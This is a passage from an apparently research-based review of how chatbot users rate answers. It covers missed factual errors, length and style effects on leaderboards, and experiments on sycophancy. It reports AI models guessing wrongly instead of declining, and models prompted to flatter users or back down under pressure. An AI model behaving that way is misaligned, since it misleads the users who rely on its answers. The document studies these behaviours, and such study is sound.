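As the easiest first step, which needs no participants, researchers could have gpt-4o answer the 4,927 original WildChat prompts and use the same judge to compare its answers with the logged ones. If gpt-4o's answers also beat the logged ones about 80% of the time, rewriting probably contributed little to the gain. If they did so only half the time, most of the gain probably came from rewriting.

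A full experiment would need people who use a chatbot as usual for their own tasks and rate each answer. The system would select some of their prompts at random, whether or not they liked the answers, and then generate new answers for the comparisons below.

| First answer | Second answer | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, original prompt | Newer model, original prompt | The effect of the model |
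| Newer model, original prompt | Newer model, original prompt again | The effect of chance |
| Newer model, original prompt | Newer model, template rewrite | The effect of the template |
| Newer model, original prompt | Newer model, rewrite based on the conversation | The effect of free rewriting |

The person who wrote the prompt would compare the answers without knowing where they came from, and could choose a tie. Outside raters and a model judge would then compare the same pairs. Everyone would see only the original prompt, but the model judge would then repeat its comparisons with the rewritten prompt visible, to test whether that changes its choices. Specialists would check the answers to questions that have a correct answer.

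The researchers could measure the effect of selection by separating the prompts whose first answer disappointed the user from the rest and comparing the two groups. They would have to use only the new answers, because the disappointing first answer would make any alternative look good.

Detecting a 55% preference with 80% power takes about 784 independent choices. If each person makes ten choices, and those choices have a correlation of 0.1, each comparison needs about 1,490 choices from 149 people. All four comparisons would need about 600 people if each person took part in only one.

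If users preferred the answers to the original prompts while outside raters, shown the same pairs, preferred the answers to the rewritten prompts, the conflict between the two studies would come from who judged the answers. The specialists' checks would then show whether users had rejected more accurate answers or had noticed that the rewriter misunderstood what they were asking.

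## Whether users notice wrong answers

Bodonhelyi and colleagues did not know which of their answers were accurate, but other researchers have run experiments with answers they knew to be right or wrong. These experiments can show how often people notice an error and whether noticing it makes them less satisfied.

### False facts and missing viewpoints

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska, Balog and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with crowd workers. In the first, 96 workers each read answers to ten questions. They rated each answer from 1 to 4 on how correct it seemed, how confident they were in its accuracy and how satisfied they were with it. The researchers prepared four versions of every answer, true or false and with or without a source, and each worker saw one version of each. One question asked where to combine hiking with Malbec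 wine. The true answer was Mendoza in Argentina. The false answer was Penedès in Catalonia, which does not produce Malbec, and the source given for it was a real page about wine tours there.

Satisfaction ratings (p = 0.306) and workers' confidence (p = 0.244) did not differ significantly between true and false answers. Having a source also made no significant difference. The paper's text reports no effect on perceived correctness, but its results table shows a statistically significant one. That effect is below the paper's own threshold for "small", so the workers noticed very little at best.

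Satisfaction correlated with perceived correctness (0.634). Most likely, workers wanted correct answers but could not tell which ones were correct. Some of the correlation may also come from workers giving high marks on every question to answers they liked.

The effect of a false fact on satisfaction also varied significantly from one question to another, so workers may have noticed some of the errors. Workers who said they were familiar with a topic were not significantly better at telling true answers from false ones.

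In the second experiment, 27 workers read answers that covered several viewpoints equally, mentioned several but developed only one, or gave only one. This time they noticed the difference, and their ratings for diversity, balance and satisfaction varied with the version. A reader can see from the text alone that an answer about Watergate and Nixon's legacy mentions only disgrace, whereas spotting the error about Penedès takes some knowledge of Catalan wine. However, a one-sided answer differs from a balanced one throughout, while a false answer may differ from a correct one only in a name or a number, so the two experiments don't show that people are generally better at noticing omissions than errors.

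### Explanations and clickable sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied whether an answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with clickable sources. Each of 308 participants saw one answer for each of the eight combinations. The questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (the answer is no). The researchers presented the answers as coming from an AI system called Theta and did not tell participants that half the answers were wrong.

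After reading each response, participants gave their own final answer and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. They then either wrote a follow-up question or ticked a statement that they were satisfied and would not ask one. In the table, "accepted" means that a participant's final answer matched Theta's.

| Theta's answer came with | Satisfied, answer right | Satisfied, answer wrong | Accepted, answer right | Accepted, answer wrong |
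|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 28.6% | 34.7% | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 71.8% | 72.4% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 65.6% | 52.9% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 87.3% | 74.4% | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Adding an explanation without sources more than doubled the share of people who were satisfied with a wrong answer. It also raised their average confidence from 4.92 to 5.47, and their rating of how well the response justified its answer from 2.81 to 5.51 out of 7. Correct answers satisfied more people than wrong ones only when the answers had sources, and the difference was then about 13 percentage points.

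The difficulty of the questions explains some of this. The researchers chose ones that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answer was usually the one people would have guessed. People would probably catch more errors on easier questions. The measure of satisfaction is also rough, because ticking a box takes less effort than writing a question, and a satisfied reader may still be curious.

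Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted their own answers. One followed the claim about Brazil with populations of 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted the answer and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent, so the contradictions seem to have helped some people notice the errors.

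A smaller study by the same researchers suggests that users still accept wrong answers when they can converse freely with the chatbot. Sixteen people answered questions with ChatGPT and could send as many messages as they liked. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 tasks, and in nine of them the participant ended up with the same wrong answer. Their average confidence in those nine answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for right answers they had accepted.

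### What people do with sources

Sources can help users spot an error only if they read them. In the experiment with Theta, participants clicked on a source for 26% of the answers that included sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, and people who didn't click reached it 24.2% of the time. Clicking may not explain the whole difference, because more careful people may have been more likely to click. Even people who clicked accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were mostly accurate.

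Experts check sources more, but still not much. In *Search Engines in the AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) watched 21 people with technical expertise use Google and one of three answer engines, which search the web and write an answer with citations. With the answer engines, participants hovered over about two citations per question and opened about one. With Google, they hovered over 12 results and opened four. This comparison exaggerates how much less careful participants were with the answer engines, which displayed only 4.3 sources on average, while Google users usually have to open a page to get a full answer. But the researchers had encouraged participants to click on links, so people may check even less outside the study.

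Participants checked sources least when a question matched their own opinion, opening 0.48 on average, compared with 1.72 when it went against their view. Users are therefore more likely to miss an error that supports what they already believe.

All 21 participants came across citations that did not support the statements beside them. People who do not open a citation may never discover this, because its presence can make an answer look reliable. One participant described just noting that a source was there and added, "I don't verify it." In the experiment with Theta, adding sources to a bare wrong answer made people less likely to accept it but raised their average confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43.

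In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 regular users of AI systems in the United States. Of these, 947 said they verified some answers but not all, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. About 81% reported receiving at least one inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days. People therefore notice some errors, but a survey cannot measure how many they miss.

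### Programmers who could run the code

Programmers can check a chatbot's answers more easily than many users, because they can often test them. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, gave ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The free version of ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5. In the study, 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information.

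Twelve programmers, 11 of them students, then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions. They could run code and search the web, but not look up the original answers. They failed to identify 39.34% of the incorrect answers. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong.

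The 77.27% figure is less surprising given that ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions the researchers picked for this test incorrectly. Someone who ignored correctness would have picked a wrong answer in about 62.5% of the cases where they chose ChatGPT. With so few choices, the difference between 62.5% and 77.27% could easily be chance. The study shows that programmers' choice of a ChatGPT answer was a poor sign that it was right, but not that they are drawn to wrong answers.

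Overall, the programmers' ratings did reflect quality. They rated the human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness and ChatGPT's 3.21, and they also rated the human answers as more useful. Ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their preferences. This is some of the better evidence that people mark an answer down when they notice it is wrong. It fits the earlier finding that inaccuracy was the most severe cause of dissatisfaction with ChatGPT, which came from a study where people reported only errors they knew about.

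The programmers tended to miss errors that were slow to check, such as ones that required running the code or reading long documentation. Seven said that ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their lack of expertise, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and missed errors. Łajewska and colleagues found much the same with crowd workers.

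GPT-3.5's error rate is out of date, but current models still give wrong answers instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that measures how often they do this, using 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share it answers wrongly rather than declining. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra and 92% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

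The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, and it measures how often the model answers them wrongly instead of declining. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, it answers about 24 wrongly and declines the other 16, so far fewer than 59% of its answers are wrong. The benchmark doesn't test whether users would notice the wrong answers.

Better models may make the remaining errors harder to notice. In *Plausibility as Failure*, evaluators recognised fewer errors as answers became more plausible and fluent. Both Łajewska and colleagues and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues chose which answers would be wrong, so their results do not depend on how often the models of the time made mistakes, but they could depend on how convincing those mistakes were.

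### When an error shows

How soon an error shows depends on the task and on what the user does with the answer.

| When the error shows | Examples |
|---|---|
| At once | Code that fails to run; a rewritten email with the wrong name in it |
| Later | A travel plan that includes a museum on the day it is closed; code that runs but miscalculates leap years |
| Perhaps never | A wrong cause for a medieval famine; a wrong diagnosis of a rash that clears up by itself |

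A program with a syntax error fails as soon as someone runs it, but only 2% of the code errors that Kabir and colleagues found were syntax errors. Another 48% were logic errors, which often leave a program running but producing the wrong result. A programmer who pastes such code into a project without testing it may not discover the error until weeks later.

The last group has the credence qualities described earlier. A patient may also get worse after good medical advice and conclude that the advice was bad.

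Few studies follow people until they discover an error. Warren and colleagues came closest, with an experiment that imitated the discovery. Each of 5,151 people saw one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine and rated their trust in the chatbot and their overall impression of it. The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct and asked for both ratings again. Some answers carried a confidence label, a percentage or source icons, which had a small effect on the first ratings, but the effect disappeared once people knew whether the answer was right. However, a researcher's announcement is more definite than most discoveries in ordinary life, and the participants had not acted on the advice.

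Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, studied 192 users and found that false answers led them to adjust their trust to the situation, including the risk and the stakes, rather than distrust chatbots in general. For example, someone who catches a chatbot inventing a museum's opening hours might check its next travel plan but still accept its advice on wording an email.

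### What to expect from immediate ratings

Most studies ask for a rating straight after the answer or the conversation, when only errors of the first kind have shown. A simple model makes the consequence clearer. Suppose that people who believe an answer give it the same rating whether it is right or wrong, and that the rating falls by L points if they decide it is wrong. Let d be the chance that they have decided this about a wrong answer by the time they rate it, and f the chance that they have mistakenly decided it about a right one. The average difference between the ratings of right and wrong answers is then

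gap = (d − f) × L

The share of errors that people catch is therefore not enough to predict the gap in satisfaction. In the experiment with Theta, people rejected 23.5% of the wrong answers on average, but also 25.3% of the right ones. If rejecting an answer means deciding that it is wrong, the model predicts almost no gap. The actual gap was small, with 63% satisfied with right answers and 59% with wrong ones. Some people probably doubted a wrong answer but accepted it anyway.

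The next table uses invented figures, with L = 2 points on a 5-point scale and f = 5%.

| Error | Noticed when rating at once | Gap at once | Noticed after a month | Gap after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code crashes | 90% | 1.7 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Museum is closed | 15% | 0.2 | 85% | 1.6 |
| Historical date is wrong | 10% | 0.1 | 15% | 0.2 |

Immediate ratings should therefore be a fair guide to correctness for code that people run before rating it, but a poor one for travel plans and historical claims. Collecting ratings a month later would fix this for travel plans, but someone would still have to check the historical claims.

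An assistant that makes more errors than another can still get higher ratings if users notice fewer of them. Suppose one coding assistant's programs crash 10% of the time, while another's always run but give wrong totals 20% of the time. If users notice 90% of the crashes and 10% of the wrong totals before rating, never doubt a correct program, and take off 2 points for each error they notice, the first assistant loses an average of 0.10 × 0.90 × 2 = 0.18 points and the second loses 0.20 × 0.10 × 2 = 0.04.

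Immediate ratings may also favour guessing over admitting ignorance. If a chatbot replies that it doesn't know when a treaty was signed, the user sees at once that their question wasn't answered. If it guesses the wrong year, the user may give it five stars. A developer relying on these ratings would have little reason to reduce the 59%, and the ratings might even improve if it rose.

Researchers can reduce the problem by asking again once the user has had a chance to find out whether the answer was right, such as after the trip or when the program has been in use for a while. Some people will not reply. Others will have forgotten what the chatbot told them, so the second request should include the original answer. When users are unlikely ever to find out, researchers can collect a rating, tell people whether the answer was correct, and ask again, as Warren and colleagues did. The second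 rating measures how satisfied people are with what they actually received, rather than with what they believed they had received.

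## How length, formatting and tone affect ratings

Users who can't tell whether an answer is true can still notice its length, its layout and how confident it sounds. People may give higher ratings for these features because they like them or because they take them as signs of accuracy.

### The lens model

Psychologists use the lens model, which Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgement in 1955, to describe how people judge something they can't observe. The judge infers the hidden quality, such as accuracy, from visible cues, such as length. If the judge has no other information and simply adds up the cues, each with its own weight, then

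correlation between perceived and actual accuracy = Rₑ × G × Rₛ

Rₑ measures how well the cues predict accuracy when given the best possible weights. Rₛ measures how consistently the judge applies their own weights, and G measures how closely those weights match the best ones.

With invented values of 0.3 for Rₑ, 0.6 for G and 0.8 for Rₛ, the correlation is only 0.14. If a user learned the best weights, G would rise to 1, but the correlation would reach only 0.24 because the cues contain little information about accuracy. Length may be an especially poor cue for chatbots because a language model can write 500 words on a subject as easily as 50, while a person usually has to know something about a subject to write a detailed page on it.

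### Length, lists and refusals

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed the PRISM collection of conversations to estimate how much weight people give to such cues. Up to four models answered each person's opening prompt, and the person rated every answer on a slider from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 models.

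A simple comparison of long and short answers would mislead if generous raters asked questions that needed long answers, or if the best models also wrote the most. Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression of this form:

rating = conversation + Σ(weight × feature) + model + position + remaining error

The "conversation" term is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it removes differences between people and between prompts. The "model" term removes each model's average advantage, and the "position" term removes any effect of where the answer appeared on the screen. The weights then show whether, for example, a longer answer got a higher rating than the other answers to the same prompt, beyond what its model's general quality would explain.

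| Feature of the answer | Change in rating per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists, headings and bold text | +1.93 |
| Fewer defects, such as repetition or a missing ending | +1.58 |
| Caution phrases | +0.05 |
| Refusals or disclaimers about being an AI | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, at 5.56 points, but this is modest compared with the 52-point gap between the highest and lowest ratings in a typical conversation. Later in each conversation, when people compared two answers from the same model, longer answers still got higher ratings, but by only 1.84 points.

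PRISM also offers some evidence that people use length as a cue. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite first answer on qualities such as factuality and helpfulness. They rated it as more factual when it was longer than the other answers, and more helpful when it had more lists and headings. Both associations were weak (0.09 and 0.07 on a standardised scale), and participants may have rated an answer they already liked highly on every quality.

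These findings do not show whether the longer answers were less accurate, because Chen and colleagues measured features of the text rather than its truth. Their proxy for factual content counts numbers and capitalised words, so an answer full of invented dates would score well. In terms of the lens model, PRISM provides evidence about how people weight cues, but not about how well those cues predict accuracy.

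The data are also observational and date from late 2023. PRISM limited the length of answers, and the median was 57 words. Chen and colleagues searched participants' comments for requests about length and found that 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, while 7% asked for a shorter one. The search missed most of these requests, so both figures are probably too low. People who get 57-word answers may well want more, but they might not give a 600-word answer a higher rating for being even longer.

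### What people say they value

Before their conversations, PRISM participants rated how important various qualities were to them. Chen and colleagues tested whether people who cared more about a quality also rewarded it more in their ratings. They matched seven of the qualities to text measures, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. When a person gave a quality one standard deviation more priority, relative to their other priorities, the weight on the matching text measure rose by an average of only 0.09 points (confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

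The result changed when the researchers replaced the text measures with other people's perceptions. They used half the participants to work out how factual, creative or safe each model seemed, then analysed the ratings of the other half. The average increase was 0.93 points, clearly above zero. People who cared more about factuality gave higher ratings to models that others perceived as factual. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with the wrong quality, so it doesn't just reflect a general preference for better models.

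People therefore seem to have some insight into their own tastes, but the text measures mostly failed to capture the qualities they had in mind. Averaging many people's perceptions also removes noise, which may explain some of the difference. People who perceived a model as factual could also have been relying on length, so the result does not show that anyone rewarded true answers.

For length, people's comments were more informative than their stated priorities. Those who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. To learn how long answers to a user should be, a developer would do better to ask the user about length than about the importance of being "helpful".

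### Confident and conversational answers

Experiments that vary the wording provide stronger evidence about tone. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A hidden instruction told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" for some answers and to be cautious and uncertain for others. The rest had no instruction about assertiveness. One group of crowdworkers marked errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality from 1 to 5.

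The researchers themselves labelled 300 examples for each kind of error to estimate how many errors there really were. Compared with these labels, the crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without the instruction, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious ones.

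The hidden instruction changed more than tone. The cautious version raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main comparison, but the remaining answers still differed in length and content. The researchers also knew what they expected to find, which may have affected their labels. The models are several generations old, but the experiment depends more on how readers respond to confidence than on how good the models were.

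Another part of the same study suggests why a cautious tone might make people see errors that aren't there. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. They told the crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, but the crowdworkers still marked these answers as less factual. Apparently, the answers' irrelevance made them seem less accurate too.

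Liao and Sundar found in *Chat but Verify* that a more conversational tone can also make false information more credible. They randomly assigned 477 people to a chatbot with a more or less conversational style. Participants, who believed they were testing a new health assistant, submitted one of several sample prompts and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

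The journal abstract attributes this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Liao and Sundar's earlier conference abstract describes the same design and number of participants but attributes the effect to a feeling that someone is present, so the cause is less certain than the effect itself.

Liao and Sundar also varied whether people could check the answer. Some had no way to check, some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, and some could choose whether to click. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but clicking a button did. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, and they may have been more sceptical from the start.

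Since the chatbot always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true from false. The style may raise the credibility of true and false answers equally.

### Citations that do not support the answer

A citation should be a better cue to answer quality than length because users can open it, although the experiment with Theta showed that most don't. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined how citations relate to preferences among people who compared pairs of chatbots that could search the web. The users wrote their own prompts and cast 12,652 votes on answers from 13 models.

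For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split each answer into claims and check whether the cited page supported each one, contradicted it or was irrelevant. They estimated how the number of each kind of citation related to the votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two models were otherwise equally likely to win, a one-unit advantage in either kind of citation, on the study's scale, would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Contradicting citations had no significant association with votes.

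Users apparently gave irrelevant citations almost as much credit as useful ones. But Miroyan and colleagues did not vary the citations experimentally, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may also contain more information. Some of the citations they classed as irrelevant were to pages on a related subject, and users might still find those pages useful. A better test would keep the text the same and change only the links.

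### How leaderboards adjust for style

Public leaderboards that rank models by users' votes try to separate such preferences from the quality of the content. Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a single strength:

log odds(A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B

If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the difference in strength is 0.41. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style:

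log odds(A beats B) = strength of A − strength of B + Σ(weight × style difference)

The style differences are in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The researchers divide the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so an answer of 40 tokens (words or parts of words) counts as much longer than one of 20, while one of 520 counts as about the same length as one of 500. The regression estimates the models' strengths and the style weights together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

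This adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Length mattered far more than formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives length a weight of 0.2381 and headings a weight of 0.0290 in a later version of the adjustment that also included tone and emoji. LMArena reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. Researchers can't tell from votes alone whether users generally like a tone or had asked for it.

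Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard in its own chat application. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that answers 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of comparisons, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won only 20%. The adjustments changed several models' ranks, and models whose scores were too close to separate were tied.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Loading time only | Length, formatting and loading time |
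|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |

These models are now old, but leaderboards still use the method. Arena publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without the style adjustment. In August 2025, it made the unadjusted ranking the default for search, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added two more terms in May 2026, after it began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt ordinary chats. One corrects for a tendency to choose the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when it comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier messages.

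### When longer answers contain more

Longer answers may win because they contain more of what users need. If so, adjusting for length penalises models for being useful. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality in ways they can't detect from their data.

Suppose two assistants answer the same 1,000 questions. On 500 of them, assistant A's answer is longer because it includes a warning the user needs, and A wins 70% of the votes. On the other 500, the answers are equally long and each assistant wins half the votes. A wins 60% overall, but a regression with a length term attributes its whole lead to length and rates the assistants as equally strong. That would be correct if A's extra text were padding that only looked thorough, but here it gives A no credit for the useful warnings. The votes and word counts would be identical in both cases, so an adjustment based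 only on them can't separate padding from a useful warning.

Scale AI's adjustment for loading time has the same problem. Users preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests users may associate waiting with careful thought. But a model that reasons for longer may also write a better answer, especially to a hard question. If so, the adjustment, which moved Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) from second to seventh, removed some of the benefit of its reasoning.

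Some evidence suggests that users reward content as well as length. In Search Arena, the weight on length was 0.334 overall but 0.156 for factual questions. In PRISM, length mattered more when the prompt was longer or the topic was controversial. Users therefore seem to value length more when there is more to say, although padding may just be easier to notice in answers to simple questions.

An experiment could separate the two by varying length and content independently. Editors would prepare four answers to each question.

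| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic content | The main points | The same points in more words |
| Full content | The main points and the useful additions, condensed | The same points and additions in more words |

The two short answers would have the same word count, as would the two long ones, and specialists would check that the longer wording added no information. The people who asked the questions would then choose between pairs of answers without knowing how the editors had made them. Their preferences within a row would show the effect of length alone, and their preferences within a column would show the effect of content at equal length.

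Extra words can also help without adding facts, for example by making a difficult step easier to follow. Researchers should therefore have some participants use the answers, for example by completing a form or explaining the advice to someone else. If people do better with the longer wording, researchers shouldn't treat the extra words as padding.

A leaderboard could then adjust only for the part of the length effect that doesn't help users. If the length weight estimated from votes were 0.24 and the effect of padding measured in the experiment were 0.10 on the same scale, the current method would remove more than twice as much as it should.

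## How agreeing with the user affects satisfaction

In several experiments, people gave lower ratings to assistants that challenged them, though it is less clear whether they minded the disagreement itself or the way the assistant worded it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or avoid challenging them at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because of it.

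### Four versions of one assistant

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts, the hidden instructions a model receives before a conversation. The "objective" version had to judge claims on their merits, point out errors and keep its position unless the user gave it a good reason to change. The "soft-sycophantic" version had to affirm the user's view before gently raising any concern. The "hard-sycophantic" version had to back down whenever users objected and never tell them they were wrong. The baseline version had no added instructions.

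Naveed and Fain first ran the four versions through published benchmarks. In one, the model answered questions from TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions, and a simulated user then repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. Another presented the same dispute from each side and measured how often the model told both sides they were not at fault.

| Version | Both sides "not at fault" | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction relative to baseline |
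|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% | 53.0% | 81.9% | −0.64 |
| Baseline | 24.6% | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 40.7% | 53.6% | 44.7% | −0.17 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 62.7% | 53.6% | 8.7% | −0.12 |

The versions did about equally well on MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test used to measure accuracy without pressure. The system prompts therefore changed how readily the model gave way under pressure, with little effect on its general knowledge. The baseline was already fairly sycophantic. It agreed with the user's opinion 71.7% of the time on a test where a model that ignored that opinion would agree about 50% of the time. The objective version agreed 54.8% of the time and the hard-sycophantic version 89.5%.

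The satisfaction figures come from a separate experiment with 200 people. Each person used one version of the assistant to discuss three proposals: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, participants rated their agreement with "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation" from 1 to 5. Mean satisfaction was 3.76 for the objective version and 4.41 for the baseline. The gap was 0.64 points (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90) after adjustment for the topic and for participants' initial opinions, confidence and familiarity with it. People also found the objective version less respectful than any other version and trusted it less than the baseline.

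Making the assistant more sycophantic than the baseline did not make people more satisfied. The estimates for both sycophantic versions were slightly, but not significantly, below the baseline. The intervals for the objective version's comparisons extend by 0.26 to 0.30 points either way, so the study could have missed a small increase. Satisfaction also had little room to rise, since the baseline was already 4.41 out of 5.

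The four versions changed people's opinions about equally often, but people's confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version and 3.6% of those with the baseline. The overall difference in confidence among the four versions was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). If the effect is real, it may be a benefit that satisfaction ratings don't capture, since someone who hears a good counterargument should sometimes become less sure.

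### Feedback on people's own writing

In the second user study, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions, which could comment on the draft but not rewrite it. People who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic version and 9 for each of the others.

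A model judge scored the first and final drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which was which. The average gain ranged from 0.24 points with the hard-sycophantic version to 0.34 with the objective one. After adjusting for first-draft quality, Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in final-draft quality between the versions (p = 0.959).

This result doesn't show that the feedback was equally useful. The difference between the objective version and the baseline could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.18 points, a wide range given that the average gain was 0.30. The emails may also have been too easy, since 64% of participants described their English as advanced. Participants rated satisfaction only in the discussion study, so nobody knows whether the writers disliked the objective version's feedback.

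### What the accuracy-approval gap leaves open

Naveed and Fain call their main result an "accuracy-approval gap", but they caution that they measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks. No participant saw the model's answers to TruthfulQA, and the question of whether governments should ban single-use plastics has no correct answer. Instructions that made the model more accurate under pressure also made it less satisfying to talk to about policy, but this does not show that anyone preferred a wrong answer to a right one.

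They also caution that they did not separate agreement from tone. The objective version was prompted to be respectful, but also to skip unnecessary praise, point out flawed assumptions without being asked and stop once it had made its point. Any of these could have lowered satisfaction. Brevity alone might have done so, since people in the PRISM data rated longer answers higher.

Another experiment suggests why extra sycophancy might not increase satisfaction. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) collected about 1,000 usable questionnaires from people who had read descriptions of conflicts at work or in private life, with AI replies that ranged from critical, through neutral and mildly supportive, to effusive. Trust in the assistant and its perceived competence were higher for neutral or mildly supportive replies than for critical ones,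 but fell as the replies became more flattering. In most cases the mildly supportive replies also seemed the warmest. Yu and Rau did not ask about satisfaction, and tone and agreement changed together across the five levels. The participants were also reading about other people's conflicts, and they might find flattery harder to resist when it concerned their own.

### Approval and disapproval in personal conflicts

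*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about interpersonal conflicts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 participants.

For the first experiment, the researchers chose four posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had not. The 804 participants imagined that they had written one of the posts, then read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the added experiment, the researchers used the same disputes but told some participants that a person had written the reply.

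In the live experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the model to treat each participant's actions as either "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or the opposite.

Participants in all three experiments then rated the quality of the response and how likely they were to use the assistant for similar questions, each on a single item from 1 to 7. They also rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

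In both experiments reported in 2025, the approving assistant's mean rating for perceived quality was about 9% higher than the other group's, and its mean rating for intention to use it again was 13% higher. In the experiment added in 2026, the difference in perceived quality was about 15%. In the live experiment, the differences were 0.46 points for quality and 0.61 for intention to return, so even the assistant that disapproved of everything must have averaged about 5 out of 7 for quality. Neither item measures satisfaction directly, though both are close to it.

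The approving assistant also made people surer that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship, by about 25% and 10% respectively in the live experiment. If the Reddit forum judged the four posts correctly, participants in the first experiment gave higher ratings to the worse advice. The live experiment can't show this, because nobody judged who had been at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and for them the disapproving assistant gave the worse advice.

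Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral assistant in their experiments because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't show whether approval raised the ratings or disapproval lowered them.

### Three weeks of agreement

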